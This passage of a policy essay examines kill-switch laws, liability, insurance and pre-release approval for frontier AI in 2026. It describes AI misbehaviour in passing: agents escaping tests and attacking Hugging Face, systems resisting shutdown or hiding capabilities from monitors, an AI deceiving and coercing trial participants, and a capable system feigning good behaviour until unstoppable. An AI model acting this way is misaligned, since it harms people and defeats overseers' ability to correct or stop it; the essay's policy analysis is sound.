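The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. It could be any of the following, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

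- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers are much better than California's triggers for reporting, because three of the four do not require anyone to be hurt. But the last is so broad that it could include the shopping assistant that bought something without permission, though the secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The exception for testing could also be hard to apply. For example, the secretary and OpenAI could disagree about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test after they left their test environment. There is also no standard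 of proof for deciding that an incident has occurred.

The secretary could order a company to suspend particular accounts, end all access or shut the system down, and companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do each. The department would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, which the department would check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that only just met the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue from the technology would lose a year of that revenue in 25 days.

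The bill would nevertheless have little effect in the colocation case. A mid-sized firm would probably earn too little from its agent to be covered. The developer might earn enough, in which case the secretary would have clear power to give it orders, but it could not stop the agent. The data centre operator could stop the agent by disconnecting the firm's machines, but renting out space would not bring the operator under the bill. The department would have to update its definitions every year and might later extend them to firms like this one.

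California's plans are less definite. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a kill switch like the one in a bill he had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require safety standards and independent testing, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that state officials "deem dangerous", which would leave officials to decide almost entirely for themselves what evidence is enough. California could give orders to a developer in San Francisco, but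 it would have much weaker authority over a data centre in Virginia.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) offers a practical test for any such order. Officials need to know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that method and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The House bill provides well for that last check, but it does little to answer the earlier questions when an agent is running on somebody else's machines.

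### Who pays for a shutdown

A shutdown also harms people who have done nothing wrong. In the colocation case, cutting the power would eventually stop every tenant's machines, and one tenant might be storing patient records for a hospital that the agent never touched. Shutting down even one model can interrupt a lot of useful work. The June order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that it hurt the people who defend against them.

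The House bill would require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, and would require a company under an order to notify users where practicable. The bill provides no compensation for users. It also lets only the company challenge an order, so a hospital that lost its software would have no say in the appeal.

This is unfair, and it could make the shutdown power harder to use. An official who knows that a shutdown will close operating theatres may wait for more evidence, and the agent may spread in the meantime. Requiring hospitals to keep a tested fallback would make the decision easier, but the hospitals would have to pay for it unless the government did.

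### Emergency powers before the emergency

Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that fear of catastrophic AI threatens to make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. The political conditions for this exist. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Officials also have an incentive to shut models down, because they can defend shutting down a harmless one as a precaution, but hesitating over a dangerous one may permanently damage their reputations.

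The government's action in June makes the warning more credible. It acted against Anthropic through an unpublished letter, on disputed facts, when the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. It reportedly had no plans to treat other models with comparable abilities the same way, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. This does not prove that the government was punishing Anthropic, but it is very hard to show that it wasn't when the order is secret and there are no published standards. The power to switch off a model also gives the government power over everyone who uses it to write, program or do research.

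There is a good argument for giving officials some such power anyway, because they will probably act in a crisis whether or not Congress has prepared for it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that the government has no standard process for judging a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies, so it resorts to export controls and pressure behind closed doors. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

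Pre-delegated authority goes further by giving a named person or local body the legal power to act without new instructions once a stated condition is met. In the colocation case, the data centre's duty manager could have advance authority to disconnect one tenant's machines as soon as the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed that they were attacking a hospital. The manager would not need to find a judge, and the law could protect the operator from lawsuits if it acted in good faith. This protection would remove one of the reasons Colgan and colleagues give for companies' unwillingness to act.

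Such a power could be much narrower than the one the government used in June. It would affect one customer in one building, and the person using it would have no obvious political interest in the result. Frazier's worry still partly applies, since governments may widen a narrow power later. But Anthropic's experience shows that leaving the law as it is does not protect anyone from improvised powers.

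Speed also makes mistakes easier. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen dismiss the House bill as policy inspired by science fiction. Their title overstates the danger, but a criminal with a forged order could exploit a switch designed to let officials act quickly. The duty manager would need a reliable way to check who was calling, preferably without relying on a network the agent might have compromised.

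Some companies want software to shut down AI systems without waiting for a human decision. OpenAI changed its response system after the Hugging Face intrusion and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This raises few civil liberties concerns when a company does it to its own agents, and only software may be fast enough to stop them. The company would still have to rely on its monitoring software, which an agent might deceive. Axios also notes that a powerful system running across many computers has "no single plug to pull".

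### Which safeguards cost time

The usual limits on emergency powers are court review, time limits, stated triggers and drills. Some of these would delay the first response much more than others.

Triggers can cause the longest delay, because somebody has to establish that the condition has been met. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. If an order depends on that term alone, experts could argue for days about whether it applies. A trigger of 10 deaths is clear but comes too late. A system continuing to run after a lawful order to stop is a better trigger, because an operator can often check this in minutes. The requirement to consult two other officials also adds some delay, but a law could allow a short initial order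 before the consultation.

A time limit would not weaken an order when it is first issued. The House bill has no time limit, so an order could continue indefinitely unless the secretary or a court ended it. If the June order had expired after three days, the government would have had to justify extending it on Monday 15 June. Instead, the order kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days. An order with a time limit could lapse while the system is still a threat, so officials need a simple way to renew it, with stronger evidence required each time.

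Court review slows the response only if it has to come first, and the House bill puts it after the order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so the system would stay off while the request was pending.

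That lets the government act quickly but gives the company less protection. A firm that depends on the government's goodwill may decide not to sue, as Anthropic did in June. It would be safer to have a judge review every order within a few days, even if nobody appealed, and to let hospitals and other users make their case. Shutting down a whole building or a power line would hurt many innocent customers, so a judge should probably approve such an order beforehand unless lives are in immediate danger. Approval could take only hours if the government had prepared the legal papers in advance and a judge were on call.

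Drills are the only one of these safeguards that makes the response faster, and they take time only before the emergency. A drill for the colocation case could be as simple as calling the duty manager at three in the morning and asking them to identify one tenant's machines and disconnect a test computer among them. It would show whether the phone number works, whether the manager accepts the order as genuine, and whether the backup generators keep the computer running after everyone thinks it is off.

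## Liability and insurance when the harm is too large to pay for

If officials cannot shut down a dangerous system in time, the law can still make somebody pay for the damage. Like other rules that apply after harm, liability encourages care only if whoever is at fault survives and can pay, which is assumption (5). The pharmacy behind the 2012 outbreak could not pay for all the harm it caused, and an AI system could harm far more people.

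### How liability deters

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. It covers car accidents, defective products and most other civil wrongs apart from broken contracts. This matters for AI because the price of an AI system reflects what it is worth to the buyer, but not the risk that it will injure a stranger. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality, and the standard remedy is to make whoever causes it pay.

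A tax can make polluters pay for the harm from carbon dioxide because the damage from each tonne is fairly easy to estimate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that nobody can estimate the harm from an AI company's decision that easily, but victims can often trace the harm to a particular system and its makers. A lawsuit can then charge the makers for that harm, as a tax would.

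Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under the negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than it should have. For example, a company can spend $1 million on a safety measure that lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. The measure is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm by $3 million. Under strict liability, a company rich enough to pay for the accident will buy it, because its own expected payments also fall by $3 million.

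### When to use liability and when to regulate

The economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should impose safety rules beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four conditions that decide the matter:

- Who knows more about the risk. If companies understand it better than the regulator, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
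- Whether the company could pay for all the harm. If it couldn't, liability deters too little and rules work better.
- Whether victims would sue. A company that expects to escape a lawsuit also has too little reason to be careful.
- What each method costs to run. Courts have work only after an accident, but inspectors have to visit safe factories too.

For frontier AI, these conditions conflict. Developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Weil adds that no regulator could write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable system safe, so the law should push companies to find out how to do so. But a developer might be unable to pay for the harm, which favours regulation. The chance of a lawsuit is also uncertain. For example, Hugging Face could not have sued OpenAI in July until somebody worked out whose agents had broken in.

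A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Weil accepts a role for rules but wants liability at the centre. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Much of their disagreement with Weil is about what happens when the harm gets very large.

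### The judgment-proof problem

If the company with the $1 million safety measure owns only $30 million, it cannot lose more than that, however bad the accident. Under strict liability the measure saves it 3% of $30 million, or $0.9 million, so the company will not buy it. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it would owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party takes too little care and may also take up activities it should avoid. A utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because other people would bear most of those losses.

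The negligence rule does better in Shavell's model. A company that takes proper care owes nothing, so it would buy the safety measure to avoid the whole expected payment of $1.5 million (5% of $30 million). But a court then has to know what proper care is. Weil prefers strict liability for AI because a negligence standard would only require well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows which precautions would make highly capable systems safe.

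Judgment-proof parties also have less reason to insure themselves. If somebody with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium goes toward damage the buyer would never have had to pay for. A government can make insurance compulsory, which works well if the insurer can see how careful its customers are and charge them accordingly. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may make them less careful. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy and spends less on inspections because the insurer would pay for an accident.

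Another remedy is to hold a richer party liable too. In the colocation case, the mid-sized firm could never pay for damage to a few hundred organisations, but the developer of the underlying model perhaps could. Weil explains in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, that in most US states a victim can collect a whole judgment from any one of several responsible parties, who then divide the bill among themselves. However, Shavell notes that extending liability reduces risk only if the added party can control the one that causes the harm, and this developer had no control over the finished agent.

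### Three kinds of harm that no court can compensate

In the interview, Weil describes three kinds of "practically non-compensable" harm, his term for harm that no court judgment could compensate. The first is human extinction, which would leave no one to sue. The second is a disaster that many people survive but that disrupts society so badly that the legal system stops working. In the third, the courts still work, but the damage is more than the company and any plausible insurance policy could pay, for example if an AI system killed a million people.

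Insurance runs out well before a million deaths. Weil believed that policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. Weil's original paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion, and he considers the true limit an open question.

Weil wrote in the magazine Noema that once a company expects bankruptcy, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Killing ten million people would cost it no more than killing one million. This matters more if, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters.

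### A 0.1% chance of $100 trillion in harm

If a firm with $500 billion releases a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the firm can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is at most 0.1% of that, or $500 million. If the catastrophe would also close the courts, the firm's expected liability is zero.

If the release earns the firm $10 billion and benefits nobody else, the firm gains about $9.5 billion on average, while society, including the firm, loses $90 billion. The firm would also underinvest in safety research. Halving the risk would be worth $50 billion to society but only $0.25 billion to the firm, so the firm would turn down a $1 billion research project that achieved this.

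A real developer may have even less to lose. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If that were all it could lose, its expected liability for the same release would be $0.13 billion.

Besides money, people at a company care about staying alive and out of prison, and some care a great deal about the public. But as Weil says in the interview, destroying the world is less bad for the people who do it than for all eight billion people together. The calculation covers only what the threat of damages adds to these motives.

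### Charging for the near miss

Weil proposes making the firm pay before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller accident suggests how bad things could have been. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond what the victims lost, to reflect the risk of the larger disaster.

In one of Weil's examples, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Punitive damages would divide that $2 billion among the participants, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

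That would be enough only if such a lawsuit were certain. If a company expects nine out of ten deployments like this one to end without a lawsuit, a $2 billion award has an expected cost of $0.2 billion. The award would have to be ten times as high to make up for the cases that never reach court.

The same applies to the firm with $500 billion. Let $q$ be the probability that its release leads to a near miss and then to a judgment. For the expected damages to match the expected harm of $100 billion, the damages $D$ must satisfy

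$$q \times D = \$100\text{ billion}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{\$100\text{ billion}}{q}.$$

The firm can pay this only if $D$ is at most $500 billion, which means that $q$ must be at least 20%.

| Chance of a near miss and judgment ($q$) | Damages needed | Most the firm can pay | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| 20% | $500 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion |
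| 5% | $2 trillion | $500 billion | $25 billion |
| 1% | $10 trillion | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| 0% | No amount is enough | $500 billion | $0 |

The 20% figure is optimistic, because the firm must also compensate the victims of the near miss, and paying would leave it with nothing. A firm with $131 billion could pay enough only if $q$ were at least 76%. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected harm would be $1 trillion, and the firm with $500 billion could not pay for it even if a near miss were certain.

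At a $q$ of 1%, the remedy still raises the firm's expected liability tenfold. That is an improvement, but the firm would bear only a twentieth of the risk it creates.

### Catastrophes that give no warning

The remedy fails completely when $q$ is zero. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that it would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, though he sees no strong reason to expect warning shots to be rare.

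The chance of a warning probably depends on the kind of system. The system in the clinical trial gave itself away over a minor goal. Weil suggests it may have had narrow aims, planned only a short way ahead or understood its situation poorly. A more capable system with larger aims would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, and then no jury would ever hear a case about it. If so, $q$ is lowest for the systems that could do the most harm.

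The incidents of 2026 show that at least some dangerous behaviour comes with warnings. But $q$ is the chance of a judgment, which is lower than the chance of an incident because somebody has to notice the incident, suffer a harm the law recognises, identify the company and win in court. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion has not produced a judgment yet.

### Objections to Weil's remedy

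American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove against an AI developer. Judges also worry about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, when punitive damages are many times the compensation, and in the clinical trial they would be 200 times as much. Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples, and that the purpose of punitive damages has always been to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little. He thinks state courts could drop the malice requirement and legislatures could do it sooner. Since companies respond to the damages they expect, a clear statute could affect their decisions before anyone had won a case.

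The chance of a disaster that did not happen is also very hard to estimate. Weil admits this, but points out that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. A jury would know more than the regulators did, because it would have seen how the system failed. In the interview he adds that errors in individual cases are acceptable as long as juries are not biased in one direction.

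This last reply works for awards a company can easily pay, but not for the largest ones. Suppose the right award is $400 billion and juries are equally likely to award $200 billion or $600 billion, so they are right on average. A firm with $500 billion would pay either $200 billion or $500 billion, an average of $350 billion. The average is too low because the firm can't pay all of the higher award but still saves the full $200 billion when the award is too low. Experts' estimates of AI risk also differ by much more than the threefold gap in this example.

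Companies might also suppress near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, they could avoid some lawsuits by training a model not to deceive trial participants, without making it any less likely to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil would base the damages partly on whether the precautions that prevent the small accident would also make the large one less likely, which would give companies little extra reason to apply a superficial fix. But companies could still hide accidents, and would be more tempted to do so as the damages rose, so Weil's proposal needs something like California's reporting law alongside it.

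*The limits of liability* also identifies gaps that no change to damages would close. Developers might move to countries with weaker liability law. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and their officials respond more to politics than to damages. If one developer's publications help a rival catch up, and a third developer then cuts corners to stay ahead, no court would hold the first developer responsible for any resulting accident.

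### Insurers in 2026

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. The insurer would judge the risk more cautiously than the developer, and the premium would make the developer pay for the risk from the start. Weil was still proposing this in 2026, according to the announcement of a Harvard talk.

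In 2026 such a rule might have worked much like a licensing system that rejects most applicants, because insurers were becoming less willing to cover even AI risks far smaller than a catastrophe. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because they did not mention it, which insurers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI.

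*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three AI exclusion clauses. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third applies to products and finished work. A lawyer who defends insurance cases told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody would know how widely they were used until policies came up for renewal.

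*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and that state regulators had approved no insurance product to replace the lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most customers haven't checked theirs. Some British insurers are instead adding explicit cover for AI, according to *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* (Law360).

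Insurers can afford to pay for house fires because the houses they insure do not all burn down on the same day. AI makes it more likely that many losses will happen together. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products and lead to thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers also have few past AI losses from which to calculate premiums.

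New firms are trying to fill the gap. The start-up Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is close to what Shavell recommends, because the insurer would see how careful its customer is. But Harbor had just raised $10 million, which would cover little of the damage from a bounded loss of control.

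Anthropic told investors in October that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its insurance has already fallen short on a smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. After a catastrophe, Anthropic could pay these only from whatever assets it had left.

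Even a willing insurer would not charge the firm with $500 billion for most of the risk it creates, because the insurer has no reason to charge for losses it will never pay. A fair premium for a $10 billion policy that pays out only in the catastrophe would be 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million. The expected harm is 10,000 times that premium.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government provide the insurance. Developers of models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, in proportion to the risk. Governments already help cover some risks that private insurers can't bear alone, such as terrorism. They would probably have to help the victims of an AI disaster anyway, so Trout thinks they should charge developers in advance.

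An agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the experts predicted earn a bonus. For example, if the experts expect 10% of their colleagues to put the risk above 1%, but 30% do, those 30% get the bonus. Under the method's assumptions, experts do best by telling the truth if they expect most others to do the same.

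Developers would still want a low fee, so Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own answer. The government would spend part of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects that more developers contributed to.

In the worked example, if the experts agreed on the 0.1% risk, the firm would owe a fee of $100 billion before anything went wrong. It would owe this even if $q$ were zero, whether or not any court survived. If the firm could convince the experts that new safeguards had reduced the risk to 0.01%, the fee would fall to $10 billion. That $90 billion saving is a far stronger incentive than any lawsuit could provide here.

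The fee depends entirely on an estimate made before the model exists. Trout says that Weil's juries would guess erratically and that companies might spend money on lawyers rather than safety. But a company facing a $100 billion fee could also spend money on lobbyists, and the experts making the estimate would have no accident to learn from. Trout also recommends tying the fee to computing power, yet criticises the fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum output and gave operators no reason to be careful in other ways. A fee that depended mostly on computing power would have the same fault unless the government adjusted it for each developer's precautions.

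Trout concedes that even governments could not pay the damages from an existential catastrophe. The fee for government insurance could still deter a company from taking such a risk, but the insurance would be worthless if the catastrophe happened.

### Making competitors pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay the full damages for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each would pay according to its riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on the guaranty funds that American insurers use to cover a failed insurer's customers.

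If the firm in the example had four rivals with $500 billion each, victims could collect up to $2.5 trillion. The industry's expected liability would rise from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still a small fraction of $100 billion. The scheme helps much more with intermediate-sized disasters. The five firms together could pay in full for $2 trillion of damage, but only about a sixth of the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The firms might also have less than $2.5 trillion by then, because a catastrophe caused by one company's AI would probably reduce the value of the others.

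Friedman expects the firms to share safety tools, agree on audits and pressure reckless competitors, since each could end up paying for the others' mistakes. The firms know more about frontier models than any regulator and can act faster. The statute might need to exempt such agreements from competition law, and officials would have to make sure the firms did not use them to keep out newcomers.

A firm might also become less careful if it knew that others would help to pay. Friedman would therefore normally make it spend everything it had first, though there could be exceptions, such as when the firm is best placed to prevent further harm. In any case, the public already bears whatever a bankrupt firm can't pay, and it is in a worse position than rival firms to watch over a developer. But the scheme depends on ordinary liability law, because rivals would owe nothing if victims could not win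 against the firm at fault.

### The American nuclear scheme

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the United States has had a scheme since 1957 for nuclear accidents too large for one company to pay for. It provides money for victims in two layers and limits what the industry has to pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the owners of each plant pay an annual premium for $500 million of private insurance. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.5 million per site.

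If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds $15 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, the current cap. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has to decide whether the victims need more help. The law now runs until the end of 2065.

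The scheme pays quickly. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use. Some families returned a total of several thousand dollars. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million they had available.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that it passes the risk of the largest disasters to the public. He thinks this can make sense for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a plant safe and can require it. Nobody can yet do the same for the most capable AI systems, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

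The worked example supports him on deterrence. With a cap of $16.3 billion, the expected liability of the whole industry would be about $16 million, compared with the $500 million that one firm faces without a cap. The nuclear scheme looks much better as a way to compensate victims of smaller disasters. American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the victims can rely on Price-Anderson. There is no comparable scheme for victims of an accident that falls under an AI exclusion.

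### When the money is due

| Scheme | When companies pay | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | After a near miss, before the catastrophe | A court at the time of the near miss |
| Compulsory private insurance | Premiums before the harm | Insurers and courts, to settle the claims |
| State insurance | Fee before each training run | The state, to pay the victims |
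| Shared residual liability | After the catastrophe | Courts, and the surviving firms |
| Price-Anderson | Annual premium before the accident, the rest afterwards | Insurers, the other plant owners and, for large payouts, a court |

State insurance, compulsory private insurance and the first layer of the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme collect money before any harm, so they can make a company more careful even if it expects no court to exist afterwards. Weil's punitive damages need a court only while society is still working normally. Shared residual liability and the second layer of Price-Anderson collect most of their money after the disaster, so they are the least reliable in a societal disruption.

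The nuclear law, as published on OpenJurist, lets insurers collect the second layer as soon as the damage "appears likely to exceed" the first, without waiting for a final judgment. But they still need a way to bill the owners and receive the money. Once payments exceed 15% of the funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first.

Even if the money is collected early, victims may not be able to use it. The families near Three Mile Island could use their cash because shops and hotels elsewhere were open. If an AI disaster stopped payments across the country, a fund worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be little use for weeks. A government preparing for this would spend some of the developers' fees in advance on food, fuel and medicine, and store these supplies where people could get them without a working bank.

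## Approval before release in the US proposals of 2026

Stored food and fuel can keep people alive after a disaster, but no payment made in advance can undo one. Fees and lawsuits also leave the release decision to the developer, which may release a dangerous model if it is willing to pay. An approval regime makes the developer wait until somebody outside the company agrees that the model is safe enough. At the end of 2026, three proposals in the US Congress partly adopted this approach for frontier models. The case for them is strongest where assumption (7) fails and people cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

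### Why irreversible harm favours rules before harm

In 1937 an American company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, without testing its safety. It killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. So even the best-known system of approval before sale came from trial and error, and Congress could learn from the disaster because it killed only a tiny fraction of the population.

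Rules against a strict loss of control have to work the first time. Nobody can write perfect rules for something that has never happened, so the approver has to decide which mistakes to risk.

An approver can block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $D$ the damage it would then do, and $B$ the benefit that people lose if the approver blocks a safe model. Blocking is the better choice if

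$$p \times D > (1-p) \times B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{B}{B+D}.$$

If the lost benefit and the damage are both $1 billion, the approver should block the model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the lost benefit stays the same but the damage is $100 billion, a risk of about 1% is enough to justify blocking it. At $100 trillion, the figure in the liability example, one chance in 100,000 is enough.

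The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner did this kind of calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). One of his cases was a particle accelerator on Long Island. Physicists had raised the remote possibility that it might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative. At that value, even a one-in-10-million chance of extinction per year had an expected cost of $60 million a year, and he wanted somebody to weigh that against the value of the experiments.

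The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, it is worth giving something up to wait, much as investors pay for an option to buy later. A blocked model can usually be released six months later with better safeguards. But Sunstein warned that precautions cause irreversible losses of their own. If a model would have helped to find a drug, approving the model later is too late for the patients who died in the meantime.

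The value of waiting also depends on the kind of release. A company can fairly easily reverse the release of a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it withdrew two models from all its customers within hours. But nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Under this formula, the risk that justifies blocking a model shrinks towards zero as the potential damage grows. If the damage is Posner's $600 trillion, a one-in-600,000 chance of it would be enough to block a model worth $1 billion, and no existing test could show that a model's risk is below that. Counting the lives of future generations as well makes the threshold far lower, and a vivid enough story could then justify any restriction.

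The same reasoning could also rule out the restriction, because a blocked model might have helped to stop an engineered pandemic, and a tiny chance of that also matters when multiplied by billions of lives. Sunstein therefore wanted regulators to count the dangers of both acting and not acting. He would guard against the worst case mainly when nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes and the precaution is not itself ruinous.

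That seems right, so a requirement for approval needs some evidence of danger beyond the size of the imagined disaster. There is some for frontier AI, since agents escaped from tests and attacked outsiders in 2026, while the accelerator's critics had no comparable evidence. The AI incidents do not show that extinction is likely, but they make it unreasonable to treat loss of control as just a story.

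### Three federal proposals

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who does the testing and how early it happens.

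The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring a licence. Its sponsor, the California Democrat Adam Schiff, announced it in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and the testing would be done by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess developers. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House's "SI Force" had just given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

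The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and four other members from both parties, seven weeks after a much longer discussion draft. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

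Under the July version, every "very large" developer would have to retain a private verifier, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would continuously assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance and precautions were good enough, but would not have to approve each model. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model by emergency order.

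Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this approach for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would quickly become outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, makes a similar case in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". For rare catastrophes, such a market has the same weakness as Hadfield's regulatory markets.

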